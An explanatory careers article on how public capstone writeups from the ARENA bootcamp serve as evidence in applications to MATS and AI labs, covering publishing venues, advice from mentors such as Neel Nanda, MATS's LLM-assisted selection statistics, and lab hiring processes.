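# Public capstone project writeups as evidence in applications to MATS and AI labs

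## What a capstone writeup is, and who advises publishing it

A capstone project is the short research project that ends a training course. A capstone writeup is a public account of the project's question, method, results and limits, in the form of a forum post, a paper or a documented code repository. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, people who want research jobs often hear that they should publish a writeup and cite it in their applications. The usual reason given is that a writeup shows research ability better than a CV does. Most people who hear this advice are applying to fellowships such as MATS or to AI companies such as Anthropic, and many have taken a course called ARENA.

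### ARENA and its capstone week

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week machine learning bootcamp in London for people entering AI safety. It takes around 30 people at a time and pays no stipend, but covers travel, housing and meals. According to its call for applicants for October 2026, the course starts with an optional week on neural network basics, followed by one week on transformers (the design behind today's language models) and how to interpret them, one on reinforcement learning, and one on evaluating models. Participants spend the last week on their capstone project.

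Participants spend that week on a research project that builds on the course, with guidance from mentors. ARENA strongly encourages them to replicate a paper's results and perhaps extend them, but it also supports other "well-scoped" projects. ARENA's call for the January 2026 course offered the same choice. Its example starts from a paper on "indirect object identification", which traced the parts of a small language model that complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A participant might use the same method on another behaviour of the model, or try to improve path patching, a technique that swaps the internal activity along one route through the network to see whether that route matters.

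A replication has a known answer to compare with, so it mainly shows whether the author can make an experiment work. Work on a new question also shows the author's research taste, meaning their judgement about which problems and experiments are worth doing, but it may well produce nothing in one week.

ARENA has also used capstone week for careers since its fifth course, after participants in the fourth, in 2024, found the ending "somewhat abrupt". Its report on the eighth course describes careers talks in June 2026 by Matthew Wearden of MATS and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, each with time for questions. Participants could also talk one-to-one with alumni who now work in the field. The capstone ran from Monday 22 to Friday 26 June, which left less than five full working days for research, and several participants wanted more time. *A Proposal for a Better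 ARENA* would go much further and devote the course to one-week research sprints, with current MATS fellows as mentors.

ARENA asks participants for a project, but its call doesn't require them to publish a writeup. It links to past capstones as examples, including two LessWrong posts, which suggests that a good capstone can become a public post.

### MATS, mentors and streams

MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a nonprofit research fellowship, is a common next step, and some ARENA alumni have gone on to it. It pairs fellows with AI safety mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. MATS now runs three programmes a year. The summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and the autumn one lasted 10, and over 80% of fellows get an extension of 6 to 12 months. A fellow's project is therefore much bigger than a capstone, so selectors have to guess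 from small projects who will manage a large one.

MATS applicants apply to streams, each a mentor or group of mentors that ranks its own applicants, so several people looking for different things may read the same application. In the ARC stream, according to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page, each fellow gets the mentor who best suits their skills and interests. The fellow and mentor then choose a project that fits both ARC's research goals and the fellow's preferences.

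MATS and ARENA both accept few applicants. MATS puts its acceptance rate at about 4–7%. ARENA counted 571 applications for its eighth course, up from about 370 for the seventh. The summary of its report gives 30 offers, but the section on selection gives 35 people selected, 8 of whom could not attend. The larger number fits the 27 who started. Perhaps the smaller one leaves out later offers that filled gaps, but ARENA does not explain the difference. On either count, about 5–6% of applicants got an offer. Selectors must therefore turn away many people with respectable degrees, which helps explain why applicants look for something else to show.

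### Where people publish

LessWrong is a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people interested in rationality. It has become one of the main places where AI safety researchers discuss work in progress. Anyone can open an account, but moderators review every first post before it goes live. LessWrong warns that it has "particularly high standards" for newcomers who come to write about AI. Moderators favour a clear introduction and signs that the author knows the earlier discussion. A rejection does little harm, since moderators give feedback and show the rejected piece without the author's username.

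LessWrong also forbids first-time authors to submit any text that a language model produced. The policy it adopted in 2026 lets established users include such text in labelled blocks, but software rejects posts that score too high on a test for unlabelled machine writing. The moderators reason that if a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the answer should not be that a model wrote the sentence and the author, on rereading it, doesn't really believe it. A hiring manager who takes a post as evidence of how someone thinks has the same concern.

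The AI Alignment Forum is a narrower site, which the LessWrong team runs on the same software and database. According to its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, part of a set of answers from 2021, only about 50 to 100 members can post there without review. Anyone else can submit a piece directly, or post it on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes it. The Forum promises a decision on direct submissions within three days. Meanwhile the piece appears on LessWrong, where it stays whatever the decision, though a complete newcomer will probably also face LessWrong's own first-post review. A beginner's post that appears on the Alignment Forum has therefore been approved by at least one additional informed reader compared with a post on LessWrong alone.

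GitHub, the code-hosting site, has no such gate, so anyone can put up a repository. A repository holds the project's code and sometimes instructions for running it. A selector can use these to rerun the experiment, which a forum post alone doesn't allow, but if the repository has no explanation, the selector has to work out what the experiment was for.

### Who gives the advice, and how strongly

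The organisations that run the programmes give more cautious advice than the popular version. Under the heading "Make Your Skills Visible", MATS tells applicants to publish blog posts and share their findings to build a track record and "cultivate strong references". Its mentors look for evidence that a person learns quickly and does strong research, and MATS lists blog posts and open-source projects alongside formal publications as such evidence. It also recommends LessWrong and the Alignment Forum for sharing ideas and getting feedback. But it also suggests strengthening a profile with a master's degree or PhD in AI safety under a good supervisor, and neither MATS's advice nor ARENA's call ranks a post above a degree or a CV.

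Getting feedback seems to be an older motive for publishing than getting a job. In its 2021 answers, the AI Alignment Forum suggested that newcomers write up their thoughts on LessWrong to get feedback, and it did not mention jobs.

On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic tells candidates that it cares about "what you can do, not where you learned to do it". It advises those who have done interesting independent research, written a thoughtful blog post or contributed to open source to put that at the top of their resume. This is encouraging for people without the usual background, as is the fact that about half of Anthropic's technical staff had no prior machine learning experience. But the advice is about how to arrange a resume, and Anthropic does not suggest sending a blog post in place of one.

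BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, comes closest to reporting results. Its *SWE AI safety project guide* describes projects of 20 to 40 hours, about the size of a capstone, for software engineers who have finished its technical course. The guide reports conversations with several hiring managers who made offers to candidates, or fast-tracked them, because of excellent projects. It also says that many graduates found collaborators, jobs or funding by posting theirs. These are all success stories, and BlueDot gives no count of the graduates who posted a project and heard nothing. There may be many. The guide reassures nervous readers that their work is far more likely to go unnoticed than to attract criticism, but that is little comfort to applicants who are counting on a selector to notice it.

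Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and mentors at MATS, goes further than any of them. Writing in 2025 for people who want to study the inner workings of AI models, Nanda called public research output "your best credential". Nanda argues that hiring managers have to bet on near-strangers with little information, while every applicant has a motive to look like the perfect fit. Managers therefore need signals that are hard to fake, and good public research is one, because it proves that the applicant can carry research through. Nanda thinks that if the record is strong enough, interviews may serve only to catch red flags and confirm that the applicant can write code and run experiments.

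This argument is about good research and does not apply to every capstone. Nanda tells beginners to treat projects of one to five days as practice and not to worry about publishing them, and a capstone takes about that long.

### Why a work sample might tell a selector more

A capstone writeup is a work sample rather than a credential. A credential, such as a degree or a job title, is evidence that an institution once judged the holder good enough. Someone who reads a writeup can check the work directly and see whether the author asked a clear question, compared the result with a sensible baseline and kept the conclusions within what the data support. A selector can't learn any of this from a CV line such as "MSc, machine learning", but that line takes seconds to read, while judging a writeup takes longer and requires knowledge of the subject.

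A public writeup also doesn't show the selector how long the author spent on it or what help they had. An ARENA participant, for example, has mentors available all week. In a work test, by contrast, the selector sets the task and the conditions, such as a time limit.

Another reason to publish, which Nanda stresses, is that good work counts regardless of the author's affiliation. Someone with no affiliation can post on LessWrong on the same terms as a doctoral student at a famous university. ARENA alumni, though, also have a credential, because the course makes offers to 5 or 6% of applicants, and those who link to an ARENA capstone will usually list the course on their CV. If one of them wins a place at MATS, we can't tell from the outcome alone whether the post, the ARENA line on the CV, or what they learned on the course made the difference.

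Publishing can also help an applicant when no selector reads the writeup. A project gives strangers a reason to write to its author, and gives the author something to show when asking for supervision. MATS links posting to references, BlueDot links it to collaborators, and Nanda thinks evidence of independent research helps greatly in finding a mentor. The mentor may matter more to the next application than the post did. Nanda considers most references nearly useless because referees exaggerate so freely, but makes an exception for references from people the hiring manager knows and trusts.

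### Three claims

People who recommend public work may be claiming any of three things. The most modest claim is that an applicant with a decent writeup does better than the same applicant would have done without it. MATS, BlueDot and Anthropic all say something like this. It is easy to believe, though a careless writeup could presumably hurt an application.

A stronger claim is that public work is better evidence of research ability than the degrees and past jobs on a CV. Nanda believes this, at least for good research in one field. Anecdotes about people whose projects got them hired can't establish it, because those people also had CVs, which the managers presumably read. Testing the claim would require comparing how well each kind of evidence predicts people's later research.

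None of these advisers claims that public work is enough on its own. Even Nanda still uses interviews, and MATS puts the applicants it advances through further checks, which vary by stream and include references, coding tests, work tests and interviews. MATS also advises people applying to streams with a coding screen to practise coding challenges.

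## Choosing a project and writing it up

Nanda advises beginners to treat projects of one to five days as practice during their first two to four weeks of research. After that, Nanda recommends moving on to sprints of one or two weeks and publishing good writeups of those that go well. A capstone takes about five days, so it could count as a long practice project or a short sprint.

Nanda tells beginners to practise writing and debugging experiments first and leave ideas and writeups for later, because people learn faster when they get feedback sooner. They find out within hours whether their code worked, but it takes months to find out whether they chose a good problem. By that reasoning, the number of days matters less than what the participant has already done. Someone who has completed several small projects can run capstone week as a sprint and aim to publish. For someone designing a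 first experiment, a writeup is only a bonus.

### Choosing a question that fits five days

Beginners have little research taste, so Nanda tells them to "cheat" by borrowing a question from a published paper, reproducing its main result and then extending it a little. When a project lasts only a week, the size of the extension matters a good deal. Nanda suggests, for example, a paper showing that a single direction in a language model's internal activity controls whether the model refuses a request. Repeating the analysis on a newer model is easy because the participant can reuse the original data, but applying the method to a concept other than refusal is harder. Nanda also warns beginners against papers that are highly technical or need a lot of computing power.

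Nanda finds that working out what is going on often takes more than half of a project. Nanda's rule is to think seriously about changing course after two days without learning anything new. Two days is 40% of a capstone, so a participant has time for only one such stretch. A sensible plan is to have the published result running by the end of the second day, and to switch to a simpler result if it isn't.

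Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) also recommends that newcomers pick projects whose story is fairly obvious in advance, such as whether one method beats the best existing method on a given task. It also helps if either answer would interest a reader, as with "Do probes that detect false statements in an older model still work on a newer one?" A team could not settle a question like "How does this model reason?" in five days.

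A question that suits the course can still make a weak post, as ARENA's example of extending the indirect object identification paper shows. That project would involve circuit-tracing, which means searching for the connected parts of a model behind one behaviour. Nanda lists this among the field's past fads and argues that finding a circuit is no longer enough unless the researcher uses it to reveal something less obvious about the model. But he also says that nobody should worry about fads in a throwaway project. A participant who mainly wants to learn can therefore follow ARENA's example, but one who hopes to impress an interpretability mentor should probably choose something else.

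### Deciding whether to publish

Nanda suggests that before writing, researchers list what they have learned, show the list to someone else, and ask how comfortable they would be defending each item. A capstone is ready to publish if its authors have at least one claim they would defend, have rechecked the experiment behind it, and have compared the result with a published number or a simple baseline. The claim can be small, such as "We reproduced this effect on a newer model, where it was about half as large." Nanda considers both careful replications of shaky results and failed replications of popular papers real contributions, but concedes that many reviewers act as if they disagree.

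If the result looks promising but the authors can name one missing piece of evidence, such as a baseline, a larger test set or a second model, they should extend the project first. Another week or two is a reasonable limit. Nanda's default at the end of every sprint is to move on unless the project is going very well, which protects people from spending two months rescuing a mediocre capstone. *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall's report on the 2023 course, mentions several participants who kept working on their capstones long after the course ended.

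Other capstones should stay private because the authors can't explain the result, suspect a bug they have no time to find, or learned only what any likely reader already knows. The week may still have been worthwhile. A past organiser of ARENA has argued that capstones exist mainly to give people engineering skills and experience of group projects. Nanda recommends spending at least an hour after each small project working out what went wrong and why. People who find publishing intimidating can start with a private document shared with a few friends.

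### Claims, summary and evidence

Nanda notes that readers will remember only a few sentences of a paper, so writers should decide which ones. Nanda recommends making one to three specific claims that belong together, with strong evidence for each, and extends this advice to high-effort blog posts. For a capstone, one claim is plenty.

The wording of a claim has to match the evidence. One trustworthy example is enough to show that something can happen, but showing that it generally happens takes many models or datasets, more than a team can usually test in five days. Most capstone authors should therefore put "in this model" or "on this dataset" in the claim itself, because a reader who stops early will miss a caveat in the last paragraph.

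Many readers stop after the summary, so it must make sense on its own. Nanda wants it to introduce the topic, name the problem, state the main claim, give at least one concrete number if possible, and explain why the work matters. O'Rourke and McDougall write in a short description of one 2023 capstone that it reached conclusions about how language models store and gather information across long prompts, but they don't say what the conclusions were. That is fine in a list of projects, but it would be a poor opening for the post itself. Only half joking, Nanda recommends spending equal time on the summary, the introduction, the figures, and everything else combined.

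Nanda complains that authors often show only that their method gets decent results, when the reader wants to know whether it beats the obvious alternative. Showing that requires a fair baseline, and people tend to make the comparison unfair by spending longer tuning their own method. Authors should also say which claims they formed only after seeing the data, and include some randomly chosen examples alongside the ones they picked.

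### An invented example: a probe and its baseline

Suppose a capstone team trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's internal activity. The probe is right on 82% of 200 test statements. The team's baseline, a classifier that uses only the words of each statement, is right on 79% of a different 200.

Both scores depend partly on which statements happened to be in the test. The standard error measures how much the difference between them would typically vary from one set of test statements to another:

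√(0.82 × 0.18 / 200 + 0.79 × 0.21 / 200) ≈ 0.040

The probe's lead of 3 percentage points is less than the standard error of about 4, so the team has no detectable gain to report. It hasn't shown that the probe is useless either, since the data are compatible with the probe being anywhere from about 5 points worse than the baseline to about 11 points better.

Suppose the team gets the same two scores with 2,000 statements each. The standard error falls to about 1.25 points, so the lead is 2.4 standard errors. If the two classifiers were equally good, a gap that large in either direction would appear less than 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.017). Nanda would still be wary of this result, though many researchers would call it significant. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* cites a study of 103 attempted replications in psychology, in which 74% of findings with p at or below .005 replicated,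 compared with 28% of those between .005 and .05. In exploratory work, where a team may have tried a dozen probes before this one, Nanda distrusts any result that doesn't reach p < .001. Reaching that threshold with these scores would take about 3,800 statements for each classifier.

For the small test, the headline "Our truth probe outperforms the baseline" overclaims. An accurate headline is "Truth probe shows no detectable gain over a word-only baseline (82% vs. 79%, 200 statements each)". With 2,000 statements each, the team could fairly write "Truth probe leads a word-only baseline by 3 points on one dataset" and add in the summary that the result needs repeating.

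The team could also have tested both classifiers on the same 200 statements with no extra work. Only the statements on which they disagreed would then affect the gap. If they disagreed on 20 and the probe was right on 13 of those, the lead would still be 3 points, but the standard error would drop to about 2.2 points. The gain would still not be detectable.

### Negative results, limits and credit

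A team with this result may be tempted to search for a subset of statements on which the probe clearly wins. Nanda thinks a well-analysed negative or inconclusive result is much better than a poorly supported positive one. He often thinks well of people who publish the former, and thinks poorly of those who make their results look better than they are.

As Nanda also points out, a beginner's experiment can fail because the idea is wrong or because the researcher made a mistake, and a reader who doesn't know the researcher can't easily tell which. The best answer is to begin the capstone by replicating a known success. If the team's code matches the published score on an older model and the probe then fails on a newer one, the failure is evidence about the newer model.

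The limits an author states should be specific enough to change how someone reads the result. From "We tested one model, and all our false statements were about geography", a reader can see where the finding might not hold, whereas "More work is needed" applies to any project.

Team projects also need a note on who did what, because MATS and employers choose individuals. Two or three sentences are enough to say, for example, that one person built the dataset and the baseline, another trained the probes, both wrote the post, and a mentor suggested the question. The mentor belongs in the note because a selector judging research taste will want to know who came up with the question.

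### Releasing the code

Nanda asks authors, if they have time, to check that their code runs on a fresh machine, to write a README (the page that visitors to a repository see first) with links to the data and model weights, and to add a notebook that demonstrates the main parts. If a language model wrote most of the code for a key experiment, Nanda recommends rewriting the experiment by hand before publishing, in case the model introduced a bug.

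Erik Jenner, who has reviewed applications to MATS and to internships at CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley, argues for releasing code because it is easier to judge than a paragraph in a CV. Jenner finds it hard to tell from such a paragraph whether a project was impressive, and assumes by default that the description is too rosy. Jenner suggests putting the main plot in the README, where a reviewer can see at a glance that the applicant really ran experiments. Jenner thinks a good README provides most of the benefit of a blog post for much less work, but isn't sure how closely other reviewers look at GitHub.

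### Rules on AI-written text

LessWrong bans LLM output in first-time authors' posts. Its March 2026 definition of "LLM output" includes a person's draft that a model has substantially revised and a model's draft that a person has revised. It excludes code and text that a model has only lightly edited. Authors may also use facts and arguments they found with a model's help if they don't copy its wording. Labelling the output doesn't exempt a newcomer, and moderators warn that they are unlikely to approve a new user's post that consists largely of labelled blocks. The rule for first posts lists no exceptions, so a newcomer is safest writing every sentence and asking a model only for criticism.

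Nanda objected to the new definition, fearing that it would require labeling several widely read Nanda posts as machine-written. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has a model tidy it up in Nanda's own style, and then edits the result. The moderators replied that they had no problem with lightly edited dictation and that their detector would not have flagged any of the posts. They trusted new users less, and one moderator complained that many of them vouch for posts that are substantially machine-written. A first-time author probably shouldn't count on the same leniency.

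Other readers have different rules on AI use. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, said in July that it would try automatically labelling posts by their score on Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. Nanda strongly recommends that applicants to the MATS stream use language models for both code and prose in their application task, but rejects documents that read like "LLM slop". An applicant could therefore submit a model-assisted report to Nanda that LessWrong would reject as a first post. Applicants who plan to use the same text for both can avoid this by writing the prose unaided from the start.

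### A real capstone

*Hyperparameter tuning for MELBO* is an interpretability capstone that an ARENA participant wrote with Aaron Kaufman. MELBO, short for "Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors", is a published method for finding changes to a language model's internal activity that bring out behaviour the model wouldn't normally show. The pair replicated the method and tuned its hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before a run.

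After the 2023 course, O'Rourke and McDougall proposed judging capstones on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and replicability, and engineering quality. This capstone is a replication, so a reviewer can learn most from it about the authors' engineering and least about their originality. The tuning should also show how well they understood the method. A reviewer can judge this by whether they tested their chosen settings on prompts they hadn't used for tuning, because the best of many settings looks good partly by luck.

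A reviewer can't tell from two names on a post which author wrote the code unless the authors explain it. A week's replication is also weak evidence of how someone would handle a larger project. One of the two authors has since done further research, and their personal site lists both the capstone and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, joint work accepted at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. For a selector today, that paper is stronger evidence than the capstone.

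### Linking it in an application

Applicants have little room to describe a capstone. On its general form for winter 2027, MATS asked for the applicant's background and told applicants to expect two long answers of about 200 to 600 words each, plus short questions for some tracks. An applicant accepted for autumn 2026 recalls in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) that the first-stage essays covered past work, projects, research and thinking about AI safety. That leaves perhaps a paragraph for the capstone, which should state the finding and the applicant's own part in it, and link to the writeup.

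Jenner advises applicants to assume that a reviewer will at first spend only a few minutes on the whole application. If an application lists seven projects, Jenner will probably look closely at only one or two, and they may not be the best ones. Applicants should therefore give their strongest project the most space and list the others briefly. A capstone that is the weaker of two projects should get one line.

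Unpublished work can count too, but Jenner tells applicants to link to it, for example on a shared drive, rather than write "available on request", because Jenner is unlikely to ask for it unless already thinking seriously about an offer. Applicants can ask reviewers not to share the file, so someone who has kept a capstone private, perhaps because it still needs a baseline, can show it to selectors without publishing it. Jenner adds that other mentors may disagree with parts of this advice, and that having the right skills, with evidence of them, matters more than presentation.

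A capstone can also help applicants answer the later, stream-specific questions, which are most often about a research direction that interests them. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* warns against proposing a follow-up that the original paper already suggests, because that shows no original thought. Someone who has spent a week replicating the paper knows where the method broke and which result looked odd, and can propose an experiment to find out why.

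## How fellowships and AI labs use public work

A language model was the first reader for most applicants to MATS's summer 2026 round. Most of the public detail about that round comes from MATS (2026), a website of 31 analyses of the fellowship's application data, dated 10 May 2026. The site has no named author, but its notes mention an internal memo and an instruction file for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so the writer probably worked at or for MATS and had a model's help.

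MATS's own outline of the round gives the same order of events as the site. Applicants submitted a general application by 18 January, and those who advanced then went through further checks that varied by stream. The site's acceptance rate of 5.7% is also within the 4–7% range that MATS publishes. These matches don't confirm the site's scoring formula, which we have to take on trust.

### From application to offer

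The counts below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Point reached | Applicants | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | A language model |
| Reached the streams | 804 | Mainly scores from a language model |
| Made at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | The streams |
| Received an offer | 126 | MATS, using the streams' rankings |

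The other 63 people on the ranked lists went on a waitlist. The first screen removed a tenth of applicants, and the second stage removed 60% of the rest. There, a language model graded each applicant's materials against written rubrics. For the empirical track, which had by far the most applicants, MATS then combined the grades into a composite score and sent the highest scorers to the streams. The site often gives the number of these high scorers as "~600", close to the 638 empirical-track applicants among the 804.

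The formula was:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical execution score came from machine learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research skills score by a relevance factor: 1.0 for experience that directly matched the streams an applicant wanted, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience.

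The composite runs from 0 to 4. A top research score of 4 adds 0.50 × 4 × 1.0 = 2.0 points when the experience is directly relevant, but only 0.50 × 4 × 0.60 = 1.2 points when it is distant. This 0.8-point difference is more than a perfect soft skills score can add (0.6). An applicant with a research score of 2.5 and directly relevant experience would get 1.25 points, slightly more than an applicant with a score of 4 and distant experience.

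A physicist or web developer may have no other experience that bears on AI safety, and a capstone close to a stream's agenda could move them from "distant" to "adjacent". This is probably the best argument for a capstone in the process. But it is unclear how much experience that move took, and a week's work may not have been enough.

### Where a person first reads the project

A project could also help in the first-stage answers about background and experience, but nine in ten applicants passed that stage anyway. It mattered more in the second stage, where it could raise the research skills score and perhaps the engineering scores. A grading model may not open links, so it may grade only the few lines about the project in the application.

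Mentors joined at the third stage, when applicants chose streams and each stream reviewed its own candidates. They were the first people to read most applications, and the first who could be expected to open a LessWrong post and judge it as research. They also saw the references' comments and the language model's recommendation on whether to advance each applicant.

MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that streams ranked about 6% of the applicants whom the model strongly recommended to them, 2% of those it weakly recommended and just under 1% of those it weakly advised against. The recommendations had some predictive value, but the streams seem to have made their own decisions, since they left out nearly all the applicants strongly recommended to them.

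MATS also sent the streams 14 applicants who had missed the cut but scored in the top tenth on CodeSignal, an online coding test. Streams ranked 5 of them. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* calls this a clear success because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced the normal way. But that lowest-scoring group had an average composite of 0.06, so low that they can hardly have advanced on that score. Everyone in the empirical track who reached the streams is a fairer comparison group. Streams ranked 19% of that group and 36% of the 14 CodeSignal applicants, but with so few people the gap could easily be luck.

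### What predicted a place on a stream's list

The site measures prediction with AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. A useless score gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one gives 1.

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for the composite across all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track. This figure overstates how well the composite predicts rankings, because MATS had used it to decide which applicants the streams would see, and a stream can't rank someone it never sees. Among applicants the streams did see, the AUC was 0.68. (That analysis counts 791 such people in the empirical track, while the table of stages counts 638, and the site doesn't explain the difference.) An AUC of 0.68 is better than chance,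 but it means the composite still puts the wrong person first in about one pair out of three.

MATS had chosen the weights by judgement, but their exact values hardly mattered. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* compares them with alternatives on 480 of the applicants whom streams saw. Weighting all five component scores equally predicted the streams' choices just as well. Weights fitted to the data did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.71 against 0.67, but the margins of error overlap widely. The fitted version gave 57% of the weight to relevant research skills, more than twice the weight of mathematics and far more than that of soft skills, and none to machine learning engineering. That is encouraging for people with research to show, but the score covers all of an applicant's research, so it doesn't show what one public project added.

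References mattered too, and those from AI safety organisations were the strongest type. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a reference of this type, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. The rate was 11.3% for the next strongest type, references from academics in AI and machine learning. Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation have usually worked with them, so the advantage may come from that experience as much as from the letter. Among empirical applicants whom the streams saw, having a reference from an AI safety organisation only weakly predicted ranking by itself (AUC 0.57).

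By contrast, the number of kinds of AI safety involvement an applicant ticked, such as courses and research programmes, barely predicted their ranking (AUC 0.525). MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* suggests replacing the tick-boxes with a question about what applicants have built, published or contributed. That question would suit ARENA alumni with a good capstone better than a box that everyone on the course can tick.

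Mentors can also value the same project differently. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that interpretability streams favoured mathematics and relevant research. Streams working on control and oversight, which look for ways to use AI systems safely even if the systems can't be trusted, favoured software engineering and soft skills. A well-engineered replication might therefore do better with control and oversight streams.

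All of these figures describe whom the streams wanted. Whether those people went on to do better research is a separate question.

### What changed after the summer round

MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes two application stages. Applicants first chose from seven broad tracks, including new ones for biosecurity and for founding organisations. Those who advanced then applied to streams. The page gives no formula, so it is unclear whether MATS still used the composite score.

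MATS has changed its tests. An applicant accepted that autumn took a coding test, mostly on writing checks for a language model's output, and a research taste test, which involved proposing hypotheses about a fictional AI scenario and putting follow-up experiments in order. Each took about an hour and a half. For the winter 2027 round, MATS added a 20-minute reasoning test to the first form and allowed three to five hours for the coding assessment. Empirical applicants had to get through these standard assessments before they could apply to a stream, so a strong writeup would not have exempted them. Applications for summer 2027 open on 17 December.

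MATS also forbids applicants to use language models to write any part of the application, unless a particular form or work test allows it, and warns that it may disqualify people who do. The analysis site had found that graders seemed to mark down machine-written text without any stated rule, and recommended a more explicit policy. If a capstone summary began as a model's draft, it is safer to write a new one for the form.

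### Neel Nanda's stream

Nanda runs a separate admissions process built around a research task. In the round that closed in August 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, plus up to two more hours writing a summary. Time spent on general learning beforehand didn't count toward the limit. Nanda looks for clear writing, good choices of problem, technical skill and applicants' scepticism about their own results, and says that the ideal application teaches him something new.

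About 32 people then entered a five-week online trial. They prepared part-time for three weeks, then worked in pairs on a two-week full-time research sprint. Nanda chose about eight for the full programme, based largely on the sprint. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the same numbers of participants for the summer round. Applications for that round were due on 23 December, well before the general deadline.

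Nanda calls public research the best credential, but he still asks applicants to do more research for his application task. The task addresses two weaknesses of public writeups by giving everyone roughly the same time and a problem in the field he knows best. Applicants may submit existing interpretability work instead, but he holds it to a higher standard. That seems fair to other applicants, since a five-day capstone takes about three times as long as the task. Most capstone authors would probably do better to apply what they learned to a new problem.

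Nanda also says he tries to judge potential rather than past achievements, and admits that the process is still very noisy. Five of the eight people he took for the summer 2025 programme had little previous interpretability experience.

Some of Nanda's trainees also applied through the central process for summer 2026, which allows a limited comparison of the two methods. Of the 23 who did, 14 failed the central scoring, but streams ranked 8 of those 14 (57%). Streams ranked 5 of the 9 who passed (56%). These similar rates may mean that the composite missed a group of talented people, but they don't prove it.

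Fourteen people are too few to show whether the composite turns away good researchers; the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 79%. They were also not typical rejects, because Nanda had already picked them out as promising. Most of the rankings seem to have come through Nanda's own process, so they may show little beyond Nanda's earlier opinion of these people. Streams ranked none of the other 892 empirical applicants who failed the scoring, but those applicants had little chance of being ranked. To find out, MATS would have to send the streams a random sample of the people it rejects.

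This part of the site also has a mistake. The writer puts the cutoff for reaching the streams at 0.00 and says the 14 fell clearly below it, but gives their average composite as 2.12, which is above the cutoff.

Arthur Conmy, a former trainee of Nanda's who now mentors at MATS, promises in MATS's *Arthur Conmy* to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't get to work with. In this case the work leads directly to an interview, but the mentors know the conditions under which it was done.

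### AI labs and similar employers

Several AI companies, most plainly Apollo Research, invite public work at the start and then set tests of their own. In its 2025 job advert *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, Apollo asks for a CV, makes the cover letter optional and welcomes links to relevant work samples. Candidates who pass this stage have a screening interview, a take-home test of about two and a half hours, three technical interviews and a final interview. The process is the same in *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* (2026), where Apollo adds that the technical interviews closely resemble the job. A capstone on testing language models would give candidates a work sample to link and useful practice for those interviews.

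The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do safety research for four months with a mentor from the company. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, applicants can share a resume, work samples and references, and explain their interest in a research area. Anthropic says it cares "much more about your ability to execute on research than your credentials", and requires neither a PhD nor published papers. In its advert for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic counts machine learning research projects and open-source contributions in an applicant's favour. Technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion follow the initial application and reference check.

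More than 35% of past fellows have since joined Anthropic full time. By then the company has seen them work for four months, which is far better evidence than any writeup. For someone who wants a job there, it may be more realistic to use a capstone to get into the fellowship than to get hired directly.

Anthropic uses live coding tools to interview candidates for its permanent technical jobs. Candidates may look things up, but they need to know the basic syntax and standard libraries, so a repository that a model mostly wrote won't help its owner much. About half of the technical staff have PhDs. The company may not select for the degree, but applicants without one will probably compete with many people who have it.

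In one advert for interpretability researchers, Anthropic asks for people who like writing up their results "even when they're null". A capstone that honestly reports a null result could be good evidence of that. Anthropic is also more relaxed than MATS about AI help with the application form. *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* asks candidates to write the first draft themselves and then lets them refine it with Claude, though they must do take-home tests without Claude unless told otherwise.

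OpenAI asks less directly for public work. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship and said it would prioritise research ability, technical judgement and execution over particular credentials. The announcement requires contacts for references but doesn't mention blog posts or code. For ordinary jobs, OpenAI's *Interview guide* lists a résumé review, an introductory call and then a skills-based assessment. It tells candidates to be ready to discuss their work and academic experience on the call. For these jobs, a capstone belongs on the résumé, and the call may be the first chance to explain it.

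### What applicants report

Personal accounts describe what happens after the application form, but each covers only one person's experience. yeedrag, a blogger who applied to several fellowships, scored full marks on MATS's coding test and got a work test from a mentor they hadn't applied to, but MATS didn't make them an offer. They did get an offer from Astra, a fellowship at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley. Astra gave applicants five hours to take a set topic, come up with hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. This resembles a short capstone, so people who have done one should find it familiar.

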